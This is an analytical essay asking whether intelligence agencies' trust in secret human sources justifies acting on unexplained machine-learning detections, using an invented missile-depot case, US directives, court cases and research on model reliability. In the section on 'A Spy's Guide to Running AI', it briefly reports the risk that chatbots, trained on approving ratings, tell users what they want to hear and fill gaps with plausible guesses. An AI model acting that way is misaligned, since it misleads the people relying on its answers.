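# Does reliance on hidden human sources justify acting on machine detections that no one can explain?

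## What analysts are told, and not told, about a secret human source

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign governments, armed groups and other targets, and assess it for policymakers. Some of it comes from people inside those targets who pass on secrets. Such a person is called an agent, or human source. The intelligence officer who meets, tasks and questions the agent is the handler, or "case officer" at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The analyst who later relies on the agent's report usually does not know the agent's name or job. Such an agent is a compartmented source, meaning only a short list of cleared people know who the agent is and how the agent gets information.

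Agencies also use machine-learning models to search satellite images, intercepted signals and other data for things of interest. Some of these models give correct answers for reasons that nobody, including their developers, can state. According to the parity argument, if analysts may act on hidden human sources with good records, they may act on unexplained model outputs with equally good records. Analysts receive a good deal of other information with a hidden source's report, and one needs to know what it includes to judge the argument.

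### Collectors and analysts

Intelligence agencies separate the people who collect information from the people who analyse it. At the CIA, the Directorate of Operations recruits and runs agents, while analysts in a separate directorate read everything that bears on their subject, including agents' reports, intercepts, imagery, diplomatic cables and newspapers. The CIA's *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004), a review of analysts' working methods, quotes the head of the analytic directorate comparing the job to doing a thousand-piece jigsaw with only two hundred pieces and no picture on the lid.

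A handler knows one source closely, while an analyst knows many from a distance, so they ask different questions. The Butler Review, Britain's 2004 inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, distinguished validation from analysis in passages that The Independent printed. Validation means checking the informant, including whether money or a wish to impress influences the reports. Analysts then examine a report's content in its own right and compare it with other reports.

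Separating analysts from collection has drawbacks. After American agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had active weapons programmes, the WMD Commission, a US government inquiry that reported in 2005, complained of "analysts who do not understand collection". Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, thought that the growing separation between analysts and the managers of collection had helped leave the agencies with thin information on Iraq. Intelligence professionals therefore still debate how much analysts should know about sources.

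### Why services withhold the name

The first reason for secrecy is to protect the agent's life. Pavitt (2004), in *Remarks by Deputy Director for Operations James L. Pavitt*, described the case of Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet military aerospace scientist who approached the CIA in Moscow in 1977. For eight years, Tolkachev passed thousands of documents on radar and aircraft design to officers who evaded surveillance to meet him at night. The Soviet authorities caught and executed him. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that if the other side discovers a meeting, the officer can hope for expulsion, but the agent can expect prison at best.

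Leaks can also come from inside an agency. Mulligan recalls Harold Nicholson, a CIA instructor who sold the names of the agency's trainees to Moscow. Each additional person who knows an agent's name might sell it or reveal it by accident, and most analysts can do their work without knowing it.

The other reason is to protect future access. Tolkachev's documents stopped when he was caught, and exposing a source also frightens off potential recruits. Pavitt, who ran the Directorate of Operations when he gave the speech, said that Iraqis under Saddam Hussein knew they could be killed and their families tortured for helping the Americans. Until the CIA put its own people into northern Iraq, it had fewer than a handful of Iraqi sources. Pavitt was answering critics who wanted the service to share more with analysts. He agreed that the information is there to be used, but held to the "need-to-know"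 principle for the details of sources and operations.

### One report, from agent to analyst

A report often begins with a question from its eventual readers, which the service passes to handlers in the field. Mulligan notes that without such a question, a handler who finds a specialised technical fact may not recognise its value and so never report it. Suppose analysts want to know where a foreign army keeps its mobile missile launchers, and a handler runs an agent who is a clerk in a rocket brigade's transport office.

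At their next meeting the clerk tells the handler that two launchers left for a depot at Varn on 2 March. She heard this over lunch from a friend who signed the movement order, and did not see the launchers leave herself. She also gives the handler the friend's name and the number of the order, complains about a missed promotion, and asks for money. The handler can watch her face and ask why the friend brought the subject up.

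The handler writes all this down, but the account of the meeting (where it took place, what the handler paid, how the clerk seemed) stays within the clandestine service. What the clerk said about the launchers goes forward, along with what the service needs to judge it. Her manner is lost first, because even a careful write-up keeps little of it.

A reports officer takes over at headquarters or in the field. The CIA calls this job collection management officer. According to its recruitment notice, *Collection Management Officer* (2019), the officer evaluates what the operations side has collected, so that it reaches readers accurately and clearly without endangering sources, and manages the exchange between those readers and the collectors. In Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6), the Requirements sections have the same role. Davies, a scholar of British and American intelligence,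 quotes a former senior SIS officer who said the sections were supposed to make sure "that goats remain goats", meaning that nobody passes off a poor report as a good one.

In the invented case, the reports officer removes the clerk's name, her post, her friend's name and the number of the movement order. Perhaps four people saw that order, and a leaked report that quoted it would lead investigators to the friend and then to her. Protecting the source may therefore make the report vaguer than what the agent said.

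The officer replaces the removed details with a source descriptor, a few lines that state the source's access, reporting record and known weaknesses without identifying the person. Access means how the source was able to know what the report says. The descriptor for the clerk might read: "A source with a three-year record of mostly accurate reporting, quoting a contact with direct knowledge of the movement." The officer might add a caveat that the source did not see the launchers.

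British practice follows the same order. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee described it in 2003, and the Iraq Inquiry, the later official investigation of the war, quoted the description in its chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. The agent reports to a case officer, sometimes quoting a sub-source, who may be quoting a further sub-source. SIS checks the information, asks experts where necessary, and issues a report containing the information, an assessment of how reliable the agent and any sub-sources are, and SIS's own comments. The committee counted the agent as the single source, however long the chain.

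A real descriptor can be very short. In April 2003 SIS merged two sensitive reports from the previous September and sent the result to a wider readership, because the source by then needed less protection. The Inquiry reproduces the source line in *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*: "A new source (with whom contact has now ceased) quoting the [sub-source]." "New" means that the source had no long track record. "Quoting" means that the person in touch with SIS was passing on someone else's knowledge, and "contact has now ceased" means that SIS could no longer question that person. Readers could not tell from the line why contact had ended.

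Without names, analysts also cannot tell how many sources they have. Two reports that describe their source differently may come from the same person. Kerr and colleagues found that American clandestine reporting on Iraq too often described the same source in different ways, so analysts believed they had more corroboration than they did.

The analyst then writes an assessment, which also has to keep the caveat about the launchers. The 2004 CIA review warned that editors can change an analyst's meaning by cutting a qualification, and that blaming a night editor the next day is unlikely to satisfy an annoyed reader.

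### The NATO grades

A service can also grade a source with a letter and a piece of information with a number, under the NATO system, or Admiralty Scale. The labels below follow *Admiralty Scale*, a version of the system for use in software.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
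| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The two grades are meant to be independent, so a report from an unreliable source can still get E1 if others have confirmed it. F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a grade. A stranger with a first report gets an F, while an E is for someone whose past reports have been poor. The clerk's report might get B3, because the clerk is usually reliable but the news is second-hand and nobody has confirmed it yet. The labels have no percentages attached, and two officers may mean different things by "usually reliable".

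### What American analysts must disclose

Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, govern what analysts tell their readers about sources. Neither uses the NATO grades.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Directive 203, sets nine standards of analytic craft. The first is to describe properly the quality and credibility of "underlying sources, data, and methodologies". The factors that a description can cover include:

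- accuracy and completeness
- possible denial and deception by the target
- the age of the information, and whether it still holds
- technical elements of collection
- the source's access, validation, motivation, possible bias and expertise

Validation here means vetting the source. Analysts can choose items from the list and don't have to go through all of them for every source.

Under the other standards, analysts should separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. They must express probabilities in fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" for 80 to 95 percent. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because "likely" is about the event, while "high confidence" is about the grounds for the judgment. If an analyst writes that the launchers are likely at Varn, that is an estimate from all the evidence,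 including the clerk's report.

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Directive 206, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote for each source they rely on. The endnote must include the originator, an identifier that leads to the source document, the title, the date, the page number if there is one, and the classification. A source descriptor should appear in the main text, and if it does not, it must be in the endnote. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the whole source base, covering which sources matter most and where they agree or conflict.

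Under the directive, the "originator" of an intelligence report is typically the agency that published it or a foreign service that supplied it, so an analyst can complete the endnote without knowing who the agent is. The analyst must also derive the descriptor from the source document, and must flag and explain any substantial change to it. In practice, the analyst passes on a description that the collectors wrote and has little means of checking it.

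ODNI's definition of a source includes data records and databases as well as people, and on a natural reading it also covers a model's output. If the standard endnote fields do not suit a new type of source, agencies are to refer the matter to the authority that implements the directive, which can then consider guidance.

Directives 203 and 206 both date from January 2015 and appear still to be in force. ODNI reapproved the standards in 203 in June 2023, and the directive's technical amendments concern annual training and the office that hears analysts' complaints about lost objectivity. A July 2026 copy of ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes both directives, with a notice that the community's policies are under review. The Federation of American Scientists' list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, records amendments to other directives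 in February and March 2025 but none to these two. This is weak evidence that they were not amended then, because the list also omits the known amendments to 203.

The closest thing to an update for AI is supplementary standard 206-01, from December 2024, on citing public and commercially available information. According to MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines*, ODNI gave the increasing usefulness of AI as one reason for the standard. It covers only open sources, so it doesn't apply to a model running on a classified satellite image.

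### What comes with a machine detection

A machine detection is a model's output marking an object, event or pattern as present in some data. To build a detector of missile launchers, a developer gathers satellite images in which people have drawn boxes around launchers. The developer then trains a neural network, a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, until its boxes closely match the human ones. Given a new image of the depot at Varn, the model might return a box around one patch of pixels, the label "missile launcher" and a score of 0.87. That score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked that about 87 percent of detections with scores near 0.87 are correct.

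The analyst receives the image with the box on it, the label, the score, the place and time, and perhaps the name and version of the model. A careful agency also includes the model's test results. The analyst doesn't receive a reason for the label, such as a human expert's "because it has eight axles and a long canister".

Often that does no harm. The analyst looks inside the box, sees a launcher, and then has ordinary visual grounds for believing it is there, so the model has only saved search time. The problem arises when the box surrounds what looks to everyone like trees. If the developer cannot work out what in the pixels produced the mark, it is an unexplained detection, meaning that no one, including the developer, can give the reasons for it in terms a person can check. The clerk's service keeps her name from the analyst, but her handler knows it and knows how she heard about the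 launchers. The analyst may have the model's name, its version and even every number inside the network, but still has nobody to ask for the reasons behind the detection.

The two specimens below are invented. Both concern the depot at Varn.

| Field | Human-source report | Detection record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Report H-0417 | Detection D-88213 |
| Originator | Clandestine service | Imagery agency |
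| Date of information | 2 March | 3 March, 10:42 (time of image) |
| Date of issue | 6 March | 3 March, 10:57 |
| Claim | Two launchers moved to the Varn depot | One missile launcher at the wooded edge of the Varn depot |
| Name of source | Withheld | Launcher detector, version 3.2 |
| Access | Works with people who have direct knowledge of the movement | One satellite image, half-metre resolution, no cloud |
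| Sub-source | A contact with direct knowledge | No counterpart |
| Record | B: three years of mostly accurate reporting | In tests, found 90 of 100 launchers; one mark in ten was false |
| Standing of this claim | 3: possibly true | Score 0.87 |
| Motive and possible bias | Paid; resents superiors | No counterpart |
| Caveat | Source did not see the launchers | Few test images showed wooded sites |
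| How the source knows | The contact handled the movement order (detail withheld) | No counterpart |
| Underlying data | No counterpart | Image attached, with box |
| Further questions | Through the reports officer, for the next meeting | No counterpart; the agency can run the model on another image |

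## The argument from human sources to machines

The analyst looking at Varn has a report from a clerk whose name is secret and a box around some trees that nobody can account for. Someone who accepts the parity argument would treat the two alike, for the following reasons:

1. Analysts are right to act on reports from compartmented sources.
2. The source's record and vetting make this right. Analysts do not also need an explanation of how the source knows.
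3. A detector can have an equally good record and pass equally thorough tests, even if nobody can explain its detections.
4. Analysts may therefore act on unexplained detections from such a detector.

The argument appeals to consistency. An agency that threw out everything it could not explain to its analysts would also have to throw out reports from hidden human sources, such as the clerk's. But this justifies acting on unexplained machine detections only if a good track record and vetting are enough on their own. If they justify trust only together with something that human sources have and detectors lack, the agency should not trust a detector as much as a human source with an equally good record.

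### How far analysts act on a hidden source

An analyst who reads the clerk's report can ask for another satellite image of the depot, raise the estimated chance that launchers are there, or tell a minister that they are likely there. The minister can order an air strike. A B3 report easily justifies asking for the image, but it would take much more evidence to justify the strike.

So analysts are right to act on hidden sources only within limits, and the same limits apply to the detector. If agencies would not support bombing a wood because of one second-hand report, their practice does not justify bombing it because of one unexplained mark. Governments have sometimes gone further on thin human reporting, as they did over Iraq, but later inquiries treated this as a failure, so it is a poor precedent.

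### What the handler knows

Most of the disagreement is about whether a record and vetting can replace an explanation. In the clerk's case, the handler and the reports officer have the explanation. When the analyst trusts the descriptor, he or she is partly trusting that those two examined the clerk's reasons and found them sensible. If the clerk had told her handler that the launchers came to her in a dream, the service would not have issued the report, however good her record. Nobody can vet the reasons for the unexplained detection in this way.

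Defenders of parity can reply that no handler sees into an agent's mind. The handler has only the clerk's word that a friend told her about the launchers over lunch, and she may have invented the friend. They can add that developers know which images they trained a model on, who drew the boxes and how often it failed in tests, and that few handlers know as much about an agent.

Both points are true, but the handler and the developer know about different stages in how a claim is produced. With the clerk, the hard question is how the information reached her, since she then only repeated what her friend said. With the detector, everybody knows how the information arrived. A satellite photographed the depot at 10:42, and the analyst has the image, but nobody can follow the step from its pixels to the label "missile launcher". From the data and tests, the developer knows how often that step has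 gone right before, but not what the step was this time.

The clerk's explanation is also useful because it contains claims the service can check, even though the handler cannot read her mind. The service can find out whether the friend exists, whether she works where movement orders are signed, and whether the order number fits others it has seen.

A closer human parallel to the detector would be an agent who reports launchers at Varn but cannot tell her handler how she knows. Suppose satellite checks of a hundred such reports have confirmed ninety. Her handler would suspect that she was protecting a contact or that the other side was feeding her information. If the service ruled out both, it might still pass on her next report with a heavy caveat, and it is hard to see why that would be wrong. A track record can therefore carry some weight without an explanation. But this agent is a much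 stranger case than the clerk, and the ordinary practice of hiding sources' names from analysts does not settle how to treat her reports.

### Three kinds of opacity

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. The owner may keep the workings secret, the person examining them may lack the training to understand them, or the model may work in a way that does not fit human reasoning. Each reason has a rough counterpart among human sources.

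| Why the analyst lacks the reasons | Who has them | What would supply them | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The handler, or the company that built the model | Clearance or a contract | The clerk, whose name and friend the service withholds |
| Lack of training | A specialist | Training, or the specialist's help | An agent's technical report on rocket fuel |
| Nature of the model | Nobody | New research, if anything | The agent who cannot say how she knows |

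The parity argument moves from sources that are kept secret to models that no one can explain. Compartmentation is a good precedent for relying on secret information, so it would support an analyst who relied on a detector whose workings an allied service understood but would not share, since someone competent could still examine them. It offers much less support when no explanation exists, even for people with clearance.

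In practice, deliberate secrecy and technical complexity mix. A company may refuse to release its training images and then blame the complexity of neural networks when no one can explain its system's detections. An agency that accepts this explanation treats the problem as unavoidable when it could negotiate for access to the images.

Opacity that comes from the model itself is also a matter of degree. An image network combines the values of many pixels into new quantities, then combines those again. Some of the results correspond to edges or wheels. Others may predict launchers well but correspond to nothing that people have a word for. Researchers have built tools that partly explain a model's predictions. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes one called LIME, which fits a simple, readable model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single prediction. If a program predicts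 that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The list is an approximation, and the complicated model may have computed something else. An analyst who receives such a list for the mark at Varn has a lead to follow up, but less to go on than the handler who knows about the lunch.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

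The reply that nobody can see into an agent's mind is part of a wider philosophical dispute. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argued that critics hold automated decisions on matters such as bail and loans to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may turn down an applicant within seconds for looking scruffy, and afterwards sincerely cite the applicant's finances. People often misjudge their own motives, and the brain is largely a black box even to those who study it.

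Hill opposes the argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* and reduces it to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Some psychological research suggests that people mistakenly believe they understand how others decide. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues traced the demand for explanations from algorithms to this belief.

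Others defend the double standard. One argument is that a machine's design can matter more than any reasons it might seem to have. In 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after its software relied on a single faulty sensor and pushed the nose down. Preventing another crash required knowing about the sensor, not just that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Engineers can inspect and change a design in ways that aren't possible with a brain, so it seems fair to hold machines to a higher standard. The other argument is that describing some networks in terms of beliefs and reasons wouldn't help anyone predict what they will do next, whereas people can usually give a helpful, if imperfect, description of themselves in those terms.

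Zerilli and colleagues support the parity argument less than they first appear to. They want machines to give the kind of explanation people give, which names the main factors behind a decision and leaves out the internal workings. They think this is often possible, and they favour some legal right to an explanation. An unexplained detection fails to meet even that modest standard.

Intelligence work also differs from lending in the questions people ask. A rejected applicant asks what influenced the loan officer's decision, and the officer may not know. When a handler asks the clerk where she heard about the launchers, she can answer without special insight into her own mind, and the service can check what she says.

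### Reliability without an explanation

The best support for relying on track records comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. Psychiatrists have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, but why it works remains uncertain. Other treatments had persuasive explanations and did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group.

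Where knowledge of causes is this patchy, a careful test can be better evidence than a plausible explanation, provided that people use the treatment or model only for the task on which it was tested. For example, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as being at lower risk of dying than others. The prediction was correct, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

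A test of a launcher detector is also weaker evidence than a drug trial in one respect, because an army, unlike a disease, can deliberately adapt. If it learns what satellites catch, it can change its camouflage, and the detector's past results then no longer reflect current conditions.

Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has developed a theory of justification based on reliability, called computational reliabilism. It builds on process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Under Durán's theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. Nobody has to trace how the algorithm reached the output. Durán and Formanek first worked out the idea for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018),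 where they listed four sources of reliability: checks of the program and its results, tests of whether results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

At first sight this is exactly what a defender of parity needs. But Durán asks for more than a good score. He means by reliability a tendency to be right across a suitable range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet, and he groups the evidence for it under three headings:

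- technical performance, such as error rates, the handling of data and behaviour in new conditions
- scientific grounding, meaning how well the algorithm's categories fit established knowledge of the subject
- acceptance by a community that debates, tests and replicates the results

To show why the score is not enough, Durán uses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the original set. Durán still denies that its output could justify believing that a person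 is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing known about either gives a reason to expect a link with the distance between someone's eyes.

A launcher is a physical object, so the detector at Varn does not have this particular problem, but it has a related one because its tests included few wooded sites. In those tests, 90 of its marks were right and 10 were wrong. If all ten false marks were at wooded sites and none of the correct ones were, the overall record would be the same, but every mark the model made in a wood would have been wrong. An explanation could expose this, for instance if the developer found that the model responds to straight shadows between rows of trees. Testing the model on a few hundred more images of woods could also expose it.

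Durán makes the same point about IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. The same applies to human sources, since three years of good reports on transport would not make the clerk a reliable source on warheads.

A detector can have a record as good as a human source's, and in one way a better one, because a developer can test it on thousands of images with known answers. No intelligence service can test an agent that way. But a record supports a new detection only if the tests resembled the new case, and someone has to judge whether they did. That is harder without knowing what the model responds to, because it is less clear which resemblances matter.

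### Two views from inside the profession

O'Neil, Lawler and Mears, in *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, recommend managing text-generating AI like a human source. Lawler was a CIA operations officer for 25 years, Mears was the agency's chief of human capital, and O'Neil worked on national security at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Two of them once ran brilliant, well-placed sources whose reports checked out for months. But the sources had learned what their readers wanted to hear and were filling gaps with plausible guesses. O'Neil and colleagues see the same risk in chatbots, because developers train them on human ratings that favour agreeable answers.

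Their advice follows the stages of running a human agent. Before adopting a model, an organisation should check how well it has performed on the specific task, where it tends to produce false information and whether it indicates when it lacks the information to answer. Users should break a problem into small questions and follow up on the answers, for example by asking what assumptions an answer rests on and what would change the conclusion. They should record what they needed to know, what they asked, the answers, which parts they could support, their own conclusions and what they did. Later they should check whether the answers held up. If the provider retrains the model, they should test it again as a new source. People should do the interpreting at every stage, and the organisation should stop using a model for the questions that matter most if its known weaknesses keep overlapping with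 them.

Much of this also applies to detectors, especially the record on the specific task, the later review and the fresh tests after retraining. But a detector can't be questioned about its assumptions, because it returns only a box and a score. The comparison is meant to make users as suspicious of AI as a good handler is of an agent who has never yet been wrong, not to give them a reason to trust machines more.

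One of their rules is that it is a mistake to keep trusting a system as much as before if it has been wrong about something consequential and the organisation cannot clearly explain why. This is a problem for unexplained detectors, because the organisation may never be able to explain the error, so one serious mistake could lower trust permanently.

McMahon (2024), a senior American intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard, sets a stricter condition in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*. The paper considers what generative AI would have to do to meet two of the nine standards in Directive 203, separating information from judgment and considering alternatives. A tool would have to cite its documents so that an analyst could retrace the finding, and keep facts apart from descriptions of them. For instance, a summary of a surveillance report should state that the driver went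 through red lights and the wrong way up a one-way street, not just that he drove "evasively". McMahon concludes that analysts must be able to "understand and explain how results were achieved", and that otherwise trust in the tools, and eventually their use, is unlikely to last.

Read strictly, that condition would rule out much human reporting, because the analyst cannot explain how the clerk got her news beyond repeating that she has a contact with direct knowledge. If it is enough that somebody in the chain can explain, the clerk's report meets the condition but the unexplained detection does not. McMahon, who also wants the human analyst to own the finished assessment, was writing about tools that help to draft analysis, and a detector that only suggests where to look may not have to meet so strict a condition. Still, the example of the driver fits Varn rather well, because "missile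 launcher" is a description, like "evasively", and the analyst has no list of the facts behind it.

### How British officials reacted

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on how senior officials treat such material. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government worked through a threat to an election. These officials received assessments based on the invented outputs of a plausible machine-learning classifier.

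They scrutinised AI-derived insights much more than is typical for other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for confirmation from sources that people could interpret. Only a minority asked for technical details such as how developers had trained and tested the models. They trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to explain why. They thought an AI-derived insight was a good reason to start an investigation, but not enough by itself for high-stakes action.

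The exercise recorded how 16 people behaved in early 2024. They knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have affected their behaviour. Their behaviour was compared with the usual treatment of other sources, so the exercise cannot show what the same officials would have done if a human agent had supplied the same claim. The researchers also expected the demand for assurance to fall as AI became more familiar.

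The officials' caution does not prove that they were right. If Bonezzi and colleagues are correct, some of it came from an illusion that human sources are easier to understand. But the officials were also dealing with a new kind of source without long experience of its mistakes, which is an ordinary reason for caution. The people interviewed did not want to keep AI out. Several thought that ignoring it could mean missing important patterns, and the study proposes a confidence rating for its outputs and an accreditation scheme for the systems. Hughes and colleagues concluded that using complex models that nobody can interpret as the sole basis for a strategic decision would seriously strain the principles of rigour and source validation.

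### Informants and drug dogs in American courts

American courts have long had to decide when the police may act on a source they cannot fully examine. For most searches, the police need probable cause, which means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. The leading case on informants is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). In May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing Lance and Susan Gates of selling drugs. According to the letter, Susan would drive their car to Florida to be loaded with drugs, and Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back. An officer found that Lance had booked a flight to Florida. Federal agents watched him land, spend the night in a motel room registered in Susan's name, and set off north the next morning with a woman in a car with Illinois plates. A judge issued a warrant, and the police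 found marijuana in the car and the house.

The Illinois courts excluded the evidence because the test of the time required police to show both how an informant knew and why anyone should believe the informant, and an anonymous letter showed neither. The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned that test, with three justices dissenting. It held that judges should weigh an informant's honesty, reliability and basis of knowledge together, and give significant weight to police work that confirms details of a tip.

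The case weakens the objection about the handler. Nobody in the police knew who had written the letter, so no one played the role of the clerk's handler, and the court still let them act. But the letter contained several specific predictions, and the police checked them one by one before they searched. The mark at Varn indicates only one thing, and there is little to check without looking under the trees.

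Drug-detection dogs are a closer comparison to machine detections. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a German shepherd named Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs at the door handle of Clayton Harris's truck. The search found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but it did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. Aldo signalled again after a later stop, and the officer found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court ruled that the state had to produce the dog's record in the field, including false alerts. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Aldo had completed a 120-hour course and a 40-hour refresher with his handler, and they practised for four hours a week with hidden drugs. Because Harris's lawyer had not challenged this training in the trial court, it was enough to justify relying on Aldo's alert.

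The court preferred controlled tests to field records because testers know where the drugs are. On patrol, nobody notices when a dog misses drugs in a car. An alert may also be correct even if officers find no drugs, since the smell can outlast them. Harris regularly cooked methamphetamine, so the dog may have smelled residue. Field records of machine detections have the same problems. An agency seldom learns about the launchers its model missed, and a launcher may have driven off by the time anyone checks the location the model marked.

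Aldo could not explain his alert, and the U.S. Supreme Court expressly compared dogs with human informants when it refused to impose a fixed checklist on either. This is about as close as a court has come to the parity argument in these two cases. But the Court had some advantages that the analyst at Varn lacks. Everyone knows that dogs detect drugs by smell, even if nobody can say which traces set off a particular alert. A search also settles the question within minutes, though it delays the driver and intrudes on their privacy. The analyst's nearest equivalent is therefore to request another image.

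The ruling also left defendants free to challenge the dog's reliability. They can argue that the tests were too easy, that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions, or that the handler cued the dog, perhaps without meaning to. All three doubts apply to a detector. The tests included too few wooded sites, so a detector used at one is working in unfamiliar conditions. An operator who expects to find a launcher at Varn can do the equivalent of cueing by lowering the score required for the model to draw a box until one appears.

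## What a source description conveys, and what one for a detector would say

In the drug-dog case, the defence could have questioned Aldo's handler in court about the dog's training, but an analyst usually has to judge a source from the few lines attached to the report. Those lines are useful if they help the analyst decide how much the report should change their confidence in its claim. Descriptions of human sources partly meet this need, and agencies could write similar descriptions for detectors.

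### Competence and credibility

In *Assessing the Competence and Credibility of Human Sources of Intelligence Evidence* (2007), David Schum and Jon Morris set out what a reader needs to know about a human source. A source is competent if he or she had access to the information and understood it. A credible source must be truthful, which means saying what he or she believes, and objective, which means having formed that belief from evidence rather than hopes or expectations. The source must also have observed well enough to get it right.

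The clerk at the rocket brigade has second-hand access, through a friend who signed the movement order. The clerk understands such orders because she has worked in a transport office for years. She is truthful if she believes what she told her handler, and objective if she believes it because of what her friend said rather than because she has for weeks expected the launchers to move. Her observation was good if she heard the name of the depot correctly over lunch. The same questions arise about the friend, whom the service has never met.

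A source can have competence without credibility, or the reverse. A general may know where the launchers are and lie about it, while an honest clerk in the wrong office can only repeat rumours. The words "a senior official with direct access" therefore describe only competence, though a hurried reader may take them as a reason to believe the official. The source line on SIS's merged Iraq report of April 2003 left readers to guess about nearly all of these attributes.

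### The same questions about a detector

Access is the part of a source description that transfers best to a detector, because the detection record already gives the image's time, resolution and cloud cover. But if the canopy covers a launcher completely, an ordinary satellite photograph shows only treetops. A descriptor should therefore state what the sensor could have recorded at that site, as well as how sharp the image is.

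For a detector, the question about understanding becomes what the people who labeled the training images counted as a launcher, and how well they could recognize one. This is because the detector doesn't understand what a launcher is for and reproduces the distinction those people made when they drew boxes on the images. If they sometimes boxed fuel trucks built on the same chassis, the detector will probably label some fuel trucks as launchers too.

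*From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on the theory of testimony, argues that even a human source need not understand what they pass on. In its example, a mole asks a colleague to pose as a double agent and feed the other side information that the colleague believes is false but that is actually true and valuable. This helps the parity argument a little, since someone who misunderstands a message can still deliver it. But the mole understood the message and chose it, and nobody has understood or chosen the mark at Varn.

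Truthfulness has no obvious counterpart in a launcher detector. Lying means stating something one does not believe, and a program that returns a box and a score has no belief separate from that output.

Objectivity has a counterpart in detectors, though it is easy to overlook. Suppose nearly all the launchers in the training images stood in military depots. The model may have learned to give higher scores to any long vehicle near a depot fence, much as a person who expects launchers at depots may see them there. This may improve its test results. But the analyst already knows that launchers are more common at depots and has allowed for that before looking at the mark. If the surroundings also raised the model's score, the analyst counts the same evidence twice. Without an explanation of the mark, the analyst can't tell how much of the score came from the vehicle rather than the fence.

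For a detector, quality of observation depends on both the camera and the network. Tests can measure the two together by counting how many launchers the model finds and how often it marks a place that has none. They will also pick up errors caused by bad training labels and misleading surroundings, if the test images include such cases and are labeled correctly. An officer reading the clerk's report can consider each attribute separately, but the detector's tests combine several attributes in a single error rate, so the analyst learns how often something went wrong without learning which part failed.

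### How officers read the grades

Under the NATO system, an officer reduces all this to a letter for the source and a number for the information. Researchers have tested how officers use and understand these grades since the 1960s.

Baker, McKendry and Mace studied a US Army field exercise in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports had been graded. Of 695 pairs of grades, 87 percent paired a letter with the number in the same position, such as A1, B2 or C3. Three quarters were B2, and officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations, according to Icard's (2024) review in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*. Some agreement between the letter and the number makes sense, because good sources usually supply true information. But when three quarters of graded reports receive the same grade, it does little to help a reader choose between them.

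*From Unreliable Sources* quotes an explanation for the popularity of B2 from Irwin and Mandel's *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (2019). They called B2 the "accountability sweet spot" because it presents the report as valuable without making the officer look overconfident or uncritical.

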